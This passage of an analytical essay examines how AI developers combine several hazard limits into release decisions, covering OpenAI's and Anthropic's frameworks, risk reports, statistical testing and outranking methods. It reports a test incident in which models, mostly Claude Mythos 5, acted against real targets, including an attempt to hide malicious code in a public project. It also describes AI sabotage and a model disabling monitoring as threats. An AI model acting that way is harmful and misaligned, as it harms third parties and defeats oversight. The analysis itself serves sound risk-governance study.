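or about 9.6%. If the risks stay the same and the years are independent as well, the chance over ten years is about 63%.

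The hazards may not be independent. If ten disasters each have a 1% yearly chance, the chance of at least one in a year is 1% if they always happen together and 10% if no two can happen in the same year. The chance of at least one is never more than the sum of the ten separate chances, so limits on each hazard do limit the total risk, though that total limit may be far higher than anyone intended.

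A committee that wants the total risk from ten hazards to be at most 1% could set each limit at 0.1%. But a system with a 0.3% risk on one hazard and 0.01% on each of the other nine would fail, even though its total risk is at most 0.39%. A limit on the total would let that system pass, but only by allowing low risks on some hazards to offset a higher risk on another. Adding up the probabilities also weights the hazards, because it treats every disaster as equally bad.

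The total risk allowed also depends on how the developer divides hazards into categories. If it splits one category with a 1% limit into two with 1% limits each, it doubles the risk it allows in that area, probably without meaning to. Merging categories has the opposite effect.

Hazards can also make each other worse. A model that can break into computer networks is more dangerous if it can also work for days without human direction, because it might then disable the monitoring that protects against other hazards. Each ability could score below its own limit even when the combination is dangerous.

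### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI adopted a clear version of the rule in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from "low" to "critical". In every category, a model's risk after safety measures had to be "medium" or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and "high" or below for OpenAI to continue developing it. In an example scenario, a model reaches "high" for persuasion alone, and OpenAI holds it back until safety measures bring the level down to "medium".

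Under this rule, OpenAI could deploy a model rated "medium" in all four categories but not one rated "high" in a single category and "low" in the other three. Plans F and A follow the same pattern. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories would probably interact and that its estimates of the levels were "speculative".

The next version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed what the limits apply to. It dropped "low" and "medium", which had played no practical role, and defined two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping people with basic training to make known biological weapons. A Critical capability brings a threat with no ready precedent. The categories are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

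OpenAI can still release a model that reaches High, but it must first have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At Critical, it needs such safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, based on the model's capabilities, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's leaders then make the final decision. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, after concluding in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards were sufficient.

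The 2025 version therefore defines a scale for capability but not for the risk that remains after safeguards. An outsider can check whether a model meets the description of High, but checking whether a risk is "sufficiently" small is much harder. The 2023 rule was cruder, but it required the remaining risk to be at a level that OpenAI had described in advance.

The 2025 levels were still in use in late 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it announced that it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's safety published in November, still assessed High and Critical capabilities category by category.

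### Where OpenAI compares hazards

OpenAI doesn't publish weights for its categories, but it had to compare harms to write the framework. The 2025 version defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If we take these as 2,000 people and $200 billion, one casualty is equivalent to $100 million of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, which works out to $20 million per death. The two documents serve different purposes, and their thresholds don't set a monetary value on a life. But deciding how large each of two kinds of harm must be to deserve attention still involves comparing them.

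Choosing the categories involves larger comparisons. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a "high" level for persuasion was enough to block a release. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and moved it to other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. People could reasonably defend either treatment, but they would have to say how serious manipulation is compared with the other hazards.

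OpenAI also ranks some hazards explicitly. It tests biological capabilities before chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results to decide the level for the whole category. The same level can also have different consequences in different categories. At High, the guidelines for biological and cyber capabilities call for security controls to protect the model and, before external deployment, safeguards against misuse. For AI self-improvement, they call only for the security controls. "High" therefore does not mean the same amount of danger in all three categories.

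OpenAI does have one rule for combinations of capabilities. If a model is High or Critical in any category and can also carry out long tasks without human direction, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. This addresses the case of a model that is skilled at hacking and can also work alone, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

### What the EU Code asks for

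The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the category for the most advanced models. Commitment 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, requires developers who sign the Code to set criteria for accepting systemic risks and determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They must then use that determination to decide whether to go ahead with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.

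The commitment's wording could mean that each risk must be acceptable, that all the risks together must be, or both. It leaves the details to Measure 4.1, a supporting provision. Commitment 3 is more explicit, since it requires developers to analyse "each identified systemic risk". But a developer could analyse each risk separately and still make one final judgement about all of them together.

The choice of reading could change the result. On the first reading, the system with ten 1% risks would be acceptable if the criterion for each risk were 1%. On the second, the developer would have to decide whether a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster is acceptable, and it might well decide that it isn't. If the Code requires both judgments, a developer needs some way to add up or compare the risks, even if it never publishes a weighting.

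OpenAI says it makes this determination for its own models by reviewing each model's level in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it documents why it considers the risks acceptable. It gives no formula for combining the categories. Its levels for harmful manipulation and most of those for loss of control are still exploratory, so people have to use judgement even for single categories.

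### Safety margins

Test results are uncertain, so a careful developer treats a model that is close to a limit as if it were over the limit. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The width of the margin can decide whether a release goes ahead. Suppose measured scores differ from the true ones by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point. If the committee wants at most a 5% chance of passing a plan whose true biological score is over 5, it can accept a measured score of up to about 4.2, so Plan B passes with a score of 4. If it wants at most a 1% chance, the limit drops to about 3.8 and Plan B fails.

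A committee might well want the stricter standard for biological misuse, because wrongly passing a plan that helps to start a pandemic would be worse than wrongly passing one that leads to more computer break-ins. That reason is sound, but it again weighs biological harm against cyber harm. Using the same 5% for every hazard also compares them, because it treats all such mistakes as equally serious. More precise tests do help, since B would pass under either standard if the standard deviation were a quarter of a point.

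### Meeting several limits with statistical confidence

Statisticians have worked out how to guarantee, with high probability, that a system meets several limits at once. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, start with a model that has adjustable settings, such as how much of its network it uses before giving an answer. The user chooses a limit αᵢ for each risk Qᵢ, such as an error rate, and a tolerated chance of failure δ. The method looks for settings for which

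Pr(Qᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every i) ≥ 1 − δ

and then picks the ones that do best on some other goal, such as low running costs.

It builds on an earlier procedure, Learn Then Test, which treats each combination of settings as unsafe until the data show otherwise. A statistical test for each risk produces a p-value, which is small when the data would be unlikely if the risk were over its limit. The largest p-value becomes the overall one. Suppose a developer wants harmful answers to be at most 1% of responses and refusals of harmless requests to be at most 5%, with δ at 10%. The settings pass if the p-values are 0.03 and 0.08, because the larger is below 0.10, but fail if they are 0.001 and 0.12. This is a worst-category rule applied to evidence, because strong evidence about one risk can't make up for weak evidence about another.

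Testing many combinations of settings creates a further problem, because some will pass by luck. Dividing δ by the number of combinations, as Rioux and colleagues did with their comparisons between models, would make many good settings fail. Pareto Testing avoids this by using half the data to find the settings that no others dominate and to order them by how likely they seem to pass. It then tests them in that order on the other half and stops at the first failure. Because the order was fixed beforehand, each test can use the full δ. If no settings pass, the method recommends none.

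Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used it to make language models run faster while limiting the loss of accuracy. The method combines a partial ordering with a set of limits, using dominance to narrow the search and the limits to determine what is acceptable. The user still has to set the limits, and the guarantee holds only if the test data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, which is unlikely when attackers are looking for weaknesses. Confirming a limit on a very rare disaster, such as system P's catastrophe, would also take tens of thousands of tests.

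### The case for limits

Separate limits also involve comparing risks, so the case for them has to be that they are a good way to weigh risks, not that they avoid weighing them.

Separate limits let the committee weigh the hazards before it knows which plan will benefit. The choice between A and B depends on whether the ratio of biological to cyber weight is above 1.5. A developer that prefers A for commercial reasons only has to argue for 1.6 instead of 1.4, and nobody can prove it wrong. If it has already published a cyber limit of 5, it can't release A without openly breaking or changing the limit.

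Limits are also easier to check. An auditor who wants to know whether A passes needs A's cyber score and the limit, and doesn't need the scores of any other plan. Adding or removing plan C makes no difference, whereas it could reverse the order of A and B when the committee rescaled the scores from best to worst. And if the biosecurity team starts reporting its scores from 0 to 100, the limit becomes 50 and every verdict stays the same. (Setting all the limits to the same number *because* it is the same number would be as arbitrary as using equal weights.)

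OpenAI gave three reasons in 2023 for tracking risks by category. First, testing a version of the model adapted to one danger may reveal more of what it can do, and acting when any one category rises errs on the side of safety, because capabilities don't all improve at the same pace. Second, specialists can design the tests for their own field. Third, safety measures can target a single danger, which reduces the need for broader, more disruptive ones. These are good reasons for measuring and reducing risks separately. Only the argument about erring on the side of safety supports deciding on release category by category, and it doesn't address a system that is just under the limit in every category.

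The limits also protect against motivated reasoning only while they remain in place. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but the developer judging the overall risk would be under competitive pressure.

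In the earlier example, limits would have slowed the drift across seven releases but not stopped it. With a limit of 6 on both biological and cyber misuse, releases 3, 5 and 7 would have failed. Release 6 would still have passed with scores of 6 and 5, even though both were higher than release 2's scores of 4 and 3. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each new system with its earlier releases.

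The committee can combine the methods in the same way when choosing among plans. With limits of 5, B and F pass, and dominance then removes F. With looser limits of 8, every plan in the table passes, and the committee again has to choose between A and B. Even those limits would be useful, because they exclude the imaginary plan with scores of 1.9, 10 and 10, which neither dominance nor a record of earlier releases could rule out. People who disagree about whether the cyber limit should be 5 or 6 may easily agree that it should be below 10.

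## How do AI developers combine several hazards into one release decision?

A system can be within every hazard limit and still be dangerous overall, so developers also need a way to judge all of its risks together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers handle this step. It found that their safety frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and that methods for judging a system's overall risk are "often absent or left implicit".

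Older industries have several methods for combining hazards. One is the weighted sum, in which analysts can give extra weight to the hazards that matter most in a given setting. More elaborate methods also model how the risks affect each other. A practice called "globally at least equivalent" lets engineers accept a change that makes one risk worse if it reduces other risks by at least as much.

Suppose a developer already uses release plan A and wants to switch to plan B, which adds two points of biological harm and removes three points of cyber harm. The switch passes the equivalence rule only if three cyber points matter at least as much as two biological points, so the result depends on the same ratio of 1.5 that decides the weighted sum. The developer has to judge only this one exchange, rather than choose a full set of weights. But the rule compares B only with A, so if A was too dangerous,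 B could pass and still be too dangerous.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer easily to AI. The harms include economic damage from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, loss of trust and violations of rights, and some are much easier to measure than others. The researchers leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Whether one unacceptable risk rules out release depends partly on what "unacceptable" means. If a developer uses the word only after considering a system's benefits and every available safeguard, then one unacceptable risk rules out release almost by definition. If it means only that a risk has crossed the limit set for that hazard, the developer still has to decide whether to give each hazard a veto or let a low risk from one hazard compensate for a high risk from another. If compensation is allowed, a committee with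 a cyber limit of 5 could still release plan A, which has a cyber score of 6, because its biological score is only 2.

### Anthropic's three assessments

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a detailed process for reaching an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current in December. It covers four threats:

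- People with basic technical training use AI to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of known kinds.
- Better-resourced groups use AI to develop new weapons of these kinds, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- An AI system sabotages an organisation that relies on it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic calls this misalignment in high-stakes settings.
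- AI automates research and development so far that progress becomes dangerously fast.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy gives no weights or formula for combining the assessments of individual threats into the overall one. It also doesn't specify whether one high rating would be enough to stop a release.

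A simple formula would be hard to write because the four threats overlap, and adding up their risks would count some of the same harm twice. Automated research could make all the other threats develop faster, and sabotage matters mainly because it could lead to other catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February roughly calculates that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. The calculation shows that Anthropic sometimes puts different threats on one scale, here to decide which ones deserve priority.

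Anthropic's own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

### When other companies' models count

This process changes if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that its systems add to what other available systems already pose. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but the current version drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe.

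Using marginal risk can change how two plans compare. Suppose attackers can already use another company's model with a cyber score of 5, and they always choose the most helpful model available. Plan A, with a cyber score of 6, adds one point of cyber harm, and plan B, with a score of 3, adds none. Their biological scores stay at 2 and 4 because the other model is no help in making biological weapons. On marginal harm, A is safer than B if biological harm has more than half the weight of cyber harm. On total harm, it needs more than 1.5 times the weight. A committee whose ratios of biological to cyber weight ran from 1 to 1.9 would therefore rank A as safer on marginal harm, though it could not rank the two plans on total harm.

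The argument is correct for a single developer, but every developer can use it. If ten companies offer models with a cyber score of 5, each can truthfully claim that its own model adds no harm, even though withdrawing all ten would remove five points of harm.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and relies partly on marginal risk in deciding to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

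Anthropic makes a related commitment to delay development and deployment when it is ahead, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This makes sense because a company with a clear lead can't argue that a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

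These rules give the board and the Trust a say in the hardest cases, but Anthropic decides which cases qualify by judging whether the industry-wide risk is "high" and whether marginal risk plays a "major" role. It has had little need to argue from marginal risk, because every threat has been rated low.

### The verdict in February 2026

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", the risk from sabotage and known kinds of weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty.

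Anthropic then added that a leading AI company can speed up its competitors, for instance when they train their models on its models' outputs. It called this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk, but did not rate it. It also listed benefits of being a leading developer, such as making safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt and giving policymakers credible information about AI.

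In a two-sentence overall determination, Anthropic judged that the risk from each threat was low, apart from the caveat about acceleration, and that its development and deployment to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It did not estimate total harm or total benefit, but noted that its discussion of benefits "may become more load-bearing" if risks rise.

This verdict applies to the company's activities as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether to release a particular model. Suppose a developer has three models whose benefits minus harms come to +10, +4 and −3. Together they pass a cost-benefit test with a total of +11, but withdrawing the third would raise the total to +14. Similarly, Anthropic mainly compared being a leading AI company with losing that position. It could have kept the position and still delayed one model or added a safeguard to another. The policy does call for assessments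 of every model it covers, but it allows Anthropic to group similar ones.

The ratings behind the verdict also had problems. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" in the chapter on automated research. According to the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

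### Changed and corrected ratings in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from a security blog, go through its ratings in detail.

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
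| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known kinds of weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
| New kinds of weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the misalignment risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, mainly because of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, without the usual safeguards and with internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets, for a total of 19 actions. Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of them. The most serious action was an attempt to hide malicious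 code in a public software project.

Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating as a precaution. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because of how the chapter adds up risk. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected harm from several sources, and it rates one of them, misalignment that someone creates on purpose, as low. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so this total can't be "very low" if the labels mean the same thing throughout. So Anthropic adds up risks within a threat, though it has no formula for combining the four threats.

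*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that a mistake in Anthropic's safeguards left filters meant to block help with biological weapons off from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million exchanges with contractors and involved about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it still changed its February rating for known kinds of weapons from "very low" to "low".

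Dominance can rank these two sets of ratings because, even after the correction, no threat had a lower rating in August than in February, and two had a higher one. Anthropic's assessed risk had therefore gone up. The labels are coarse, though, so a threat's risk could have fallen slightly without changing its rating.

Anthropic nevertheless found, as it had before, that its activities passed the societal cost-benefit test, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether they passed comfortably both times or only narrowly in August, because Anthropic hasn't published how high the ratings could go before the test failed.

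External reviewers checked some of the ratings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold for automated research. (Anthropic had revised that threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers, to clarify that AI progress has to speed up overall.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call a relatively lightweight review. Each review covers a single threat, so it can show that an input to the overall verdict is wrong, but it doesn't test how Anthropic weighed the threats against each other or against the benefits.

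### A hazard without a rating

Offensive cyber capability isn't one of the policy's four threats, so it has no chapter or rating of its own. In a formal ranking, that would amount to a weight of zero, but according to the security blog, cyber evidence led to more of the changes in the August report than anything else. This evidence raised the misalignment rating and influenced decisions about monitoring and keeping customer data.

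When tests showed a large jump in offensive cyber ability, Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to invited organisations, as part of a project to secure important software. It offered the technology to the public only after building stronger safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but blocks more requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes the same arrangement, with extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

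Anthropic gave trusted defenders the version with fewer restrictions and everyone else the version with more. This resembles a search for a better release plan more than a choice between plans A and B. Splitting access can keep much of the benefit while adding less risk than a single release would. But it still involves trade-offs, because the extra filters also block some legitimate work. According to the security blog, equally capable models from other companies are also freely available. If this marginal-risk argument is right, the restrictions have more drawbacks and reduce risk less than they seem to.

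### Model 2

The August report also revealed an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic described it as more capable than Mythos 5 in some areas, less capable in others, and slightly more capable overall. On an internal test of diagnosing past problems from Anthropic's work, Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. On Anthropic's broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress.

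Dominance can't rank two models when each is better than the other at something. To call Model 2 slightly more capable "overall", Anthropic had to give some abilities more weight than others, at least informally. An overall comparison also leaves out what matters most for safety, because two models with the same overall capability can have very different risk profiles. For example, a model that is better at research and worse at biology might pose more risk from automated research and less from weapons.

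Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons for withholding it, including danger and a wish not to speed up competitors, but these are guesses. Model 2 is still a good example of a mixed comparison, although the public evidence doesn't show that safety concerns blocked its release.

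Keeping a model inside the company also differs from option N, no release. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and tasks it does with some independence. If a developer used a system like plan A only internally, the risk of public misuse might fall close to zero. But the loss-of-control score could stay at 3 or rise, because the system might help build its successors, and someone could also steal it.

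Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how developers decide to deploy models internally than about how they decide to release them publicly. Anthropic now reviews models before wide internal use, and it first tried Model 2 in settings with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and must rely mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

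### Did cyber risk veto Astra?

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a clearer case of one hazard holding up a release. Axios reported that doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities, which led OpenAI to tighten its controls in August, also slowed the release. OpenAI went ahead in September, once it judged its safeguards sufficient.

Cyber risk acted as a temporary veto. OpenAI attributed the delay to cyber risk alone, and a judgement about safeguards against that risk ended it. No public evidence suggests that a low biological risk could have offset a high cyber risk. This fits OpenAI's framework, which treats each risk category separately.

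However, a weighted sum could have produced the same sequence. If the expected harm from cyberattacks was large enough, the total would have been too high before the safeguards and acceptable after them. We could distinguish a weighted sum from a strict limit only if some other part of the risk profile changed. For example, making Astra safer on biology might have allowed an earlier release under a weighted sum, but not under a strict limit.

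Even a strict limit lets developers weigh benefits against risks if it requires "sufficient" safeguards, because the model's usefulness is an obvious reason to accept more of the remaining cyber risk. The weighing may have moved from the overall decision to the judgement about one hazard.

| Decision | Best description | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic continues development, February and August | Unstated weighing of harms and benefits | The ratings at which the test would fail |
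| Anthropic delays public access to Mythos-class models | A cyber limit, met by adding safeguards | How much cyber risk was too much |
| OpenAI delays and then releases Astra | A cyber limit, met by adding safeguards | Whether other hazards or benefits affected the decision |
| Anthropic keeps Model 2 internal | Ordinary product development, by its own account | Whether risk would have blocked a release |

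Dominance doesn't explain any of these decisions, since it can't rank a useful but risky release against no release. It is more helpful for comparing versions of the same release. A version with an extra safeguard dominates one without it if the safeguard reduces one risk without increasing any other risk or reducing the benefits.

### Why low ratings make the decision easy

When every hazard is low, people can agree on whether to release a system without agreeing on how to weight the hazards. Suppose a system has an expected harm of at most 1 from each of four hazards, and its benefit is worth 10 on the same scale. With weights of 1, the total harm is at most 4. Someone who multiplied all four weights by 2.4 would get a total of at most 9.6 and still approve the release. A weighted sum, a limit of 2 on each hazard and an informal judgement would all lead to approval.

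If one threat then rises to 5 and the others stay at 1, the total with weights of 1 is 8, and the release still passes. Someone who gives the higher threat a weight of 1.5 gets 10.5 and rejects the release. Anyone who sets a limit of 2 on each threat also rejects it. People who agreed before now disagree, so the developer needs a reason to prefer one method or weight.

How soon that happens depends on what "low" means. Mowshowitz reports that, in Anthropic's August estimate for new kinds of weapons, each capable group has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. With ten such groups, the chance of a catastrophe in a decade would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range Anthropic cites.

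The top of that range, a 1 in 50 chance per decade, is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic also estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and that a new weapon could be at least ten times worse. At ten times the damage, the top of the range (about 0.2% a year) would mean about twice that expected damage, and the bottom would mean about one two-hundredth of it. Only the risk that a model adds counts against releasing it, and that may be small. But the probabilities described as "low" differ enough that they could lead to opposite decisions.

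Combining the ratings may soon get harder. Anthropic was much less sure whether Mythos 5 had reached the threshold for new kinds of weapons than it had been with earlier models. Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research also no longer detect improvements. If one rating rises to "medium" or "high" while the others stay low, Anthropic will have to answer the question that Ziosi and colleagues left open. Its policy specifies who would answer it but not what standard they should use.

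### Should developers rely on judgement?

Anthropic defends its flexible approach by arguing that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. Under earlier versions of its policy, it found that lists of required controls were too rigid and that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. It now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a system is safe.

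Cyber risk is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic didn't include it in its list of four threats, so it could have released its Mythos models to everyone if it had followed the list mechanically. People noticed the danger and acted on it anyway. Mowshowitz, who is critical of much of the August report, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made what seem like good decisions about what to release and when. He expects them to hold back an obviously risky model even if it is technically below a threshold.

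He also expects the reverse, that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a company will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He accepts that rules sometimes need to change, but wants companies to keep their commitments even when doing so has drawbacks, because people under pressure to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply. He adds that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test.

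Vague risk labels make release decisions harder to check. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium" where Anthropic calls it "low", and without definitions of the levels neither can show that the other is wrong. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also accepts in its policy that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments of all leading developers. Aviation already has something similar. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US regulator, rather than each airline or manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

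The critics have the better argument about the final step. Flexibility is valuable when choosing tests and safeguards, because these go out of date quickly, but it is harder to see why a developer needs it when deciding how bad the ratings must be to block a release. Anthropic could keep its case-by-case assessments and still announce in advance that, for example, one "high" rating or two "medium" ones would fail its cost-benefit test. This rule would be crude and would work only if Anthropic defined the levels. But like a published hazard limit, it would commit Anthropic before anyone knew which model it would block.

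## What can settle the choice when the ranking does not?

Even with a partial ordering, good records and published limits, a developer can find that both plan A (2, 6, 3) and plan B (4, 3, 3) are permitted. To choose, it needs a better plan, new evidence, a further rule, or someone with the authority to pick.

### Improving one of the plans

If engineers can cut A's cyber score from 6 to 3 without changing anything else, the result is the earlier plan E (2, 3, 3), which dominates B. Dominance requires the full three-point cut, but a smaller one may be enough for a committee that has agreed on a range of weightings. If the cyber score fell by one point, to 5, A and B would be level when biological and cyber harm had equal weight, and A would be safer whenever biological harm had more. A committee whose ratios of biological to cyber weight run from 1 to 1.9 could then rank A above B.

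Redesign takes time and money, and often makes a plan less useful. If extra filters lowered A's benefit from 5 to 4.5, dominance would no longer rank the plans. But most people would find it easier to weigh half a point of benefit against two points of biological harm than to make the original comparison.

### Waiting for evidence

More testing helps only if the gap in the ranking is tentative and the results could change the choice. Suppose the committee would release B without more testing, but A's true cyber score is equally likely to be 3 or 9 and a month of testing would show which. If the score is 3, the committee switches to A and avoids two points of biological harm. If it is 9, the committee stays with B. Testing therefore avoids one point of biological harm on average.

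Suppose also that the model will be obsolete in two years whatever its release date. Delaying release by a month then loses a twenty-fourth of B's benefit, or about 0.2 points. Waiting is worth it unless a point of benefit is worth about five points of biological harm or more, and the harm avoided during that month makes the case for waiting slightly stronger. But a test that could only place A's score between 5 and 7 would leave A and B unranked whatever the result.

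### Releasing in stages

Some evidence comes only from releasing a model. A staged release starts with a few users and follows a rule written in advance. For example, the developer could double the number of users each month while confirmed attacks stay below ten, stop expanding at ten and withdraw the model at thirty.

A staged release is worth its drawbacks if the first stage limits the harm, the evidence arrives before most of the harm does, and the developer can still undo the release. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

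These conditions give the committee a reason to start with A. A's weak point is cyber misuse, and attacks are probably frequent enough for a month of limited use to show whether a score of 6 is about right. A month without incidents would be little evidence about B's weak point, biological misuse, because catastrophes are rare, and a single user might be enough to cause one. The committee could start with A and switch to B if attacks exceed a stated level. This plan works only if early users resemble later ones. Invited security companies may not, and attackers may wait until access widens.

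### Outranking methods

If the plans and the evidence are fixed, the committee can add a decision rule, such as one from the ELECTRE methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. These methods compare two plans by adding up the weights of the criteria that support ranking one above the other, but a large enough disadvantage on a single criterion can block that ranking. The committee might, for example, give biological misuse a weight of 50%, cyber misuse 30% and loss of control 20%.

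A plan's concordance is the share of the total weight given to hazards on which it is at least as safe as the other plan. A is at least as safe as B on biological misuse and loss of control, so its concordance is 70%, while B's is 50%. If the required concordance is 65%, only A passes.

Discordance measures the strongest objection. A is three points worse than B on a ten-point cyber scale, so the discordance is 0.3. A veto threshold sets how large an objection can be before it blocks the result. A outranks B if the threshold is four points, but at 2.5 points the cyber objection blocks that result, and the plans are unranked again because B still lacks a majority.

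A would win by the same 70% if its biological advantage were a tenth of a point instead of two points, because the vote shares aren't exchange rates between points. The committee therefore doesn't have to say how many cyber points a biological point is worth, but the method loses information about how much safer each plan is. With equal vote shares, both plans get 67% and tie. ELECTRE can also produce a cycle, as it would for the three plans that cycled under majority voting if the shares were equal and the veto were set at four points.

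PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, accounts for the size of each advantage. It converts the advantage into a strength between 0 and 1 and multiplies that by the hazard's weight. Suppose the strength rises evenly to 1 at an advantage of four points, and the weights equal the vote shares. A then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 against B, and B scores 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 against A. Each plan's outgoing flow is its average score against the other three plans, and its incoming flow is their average score against it.

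| Plan | Outgoing flow | Incoming flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.142 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.417 | −0.392 |
| D | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

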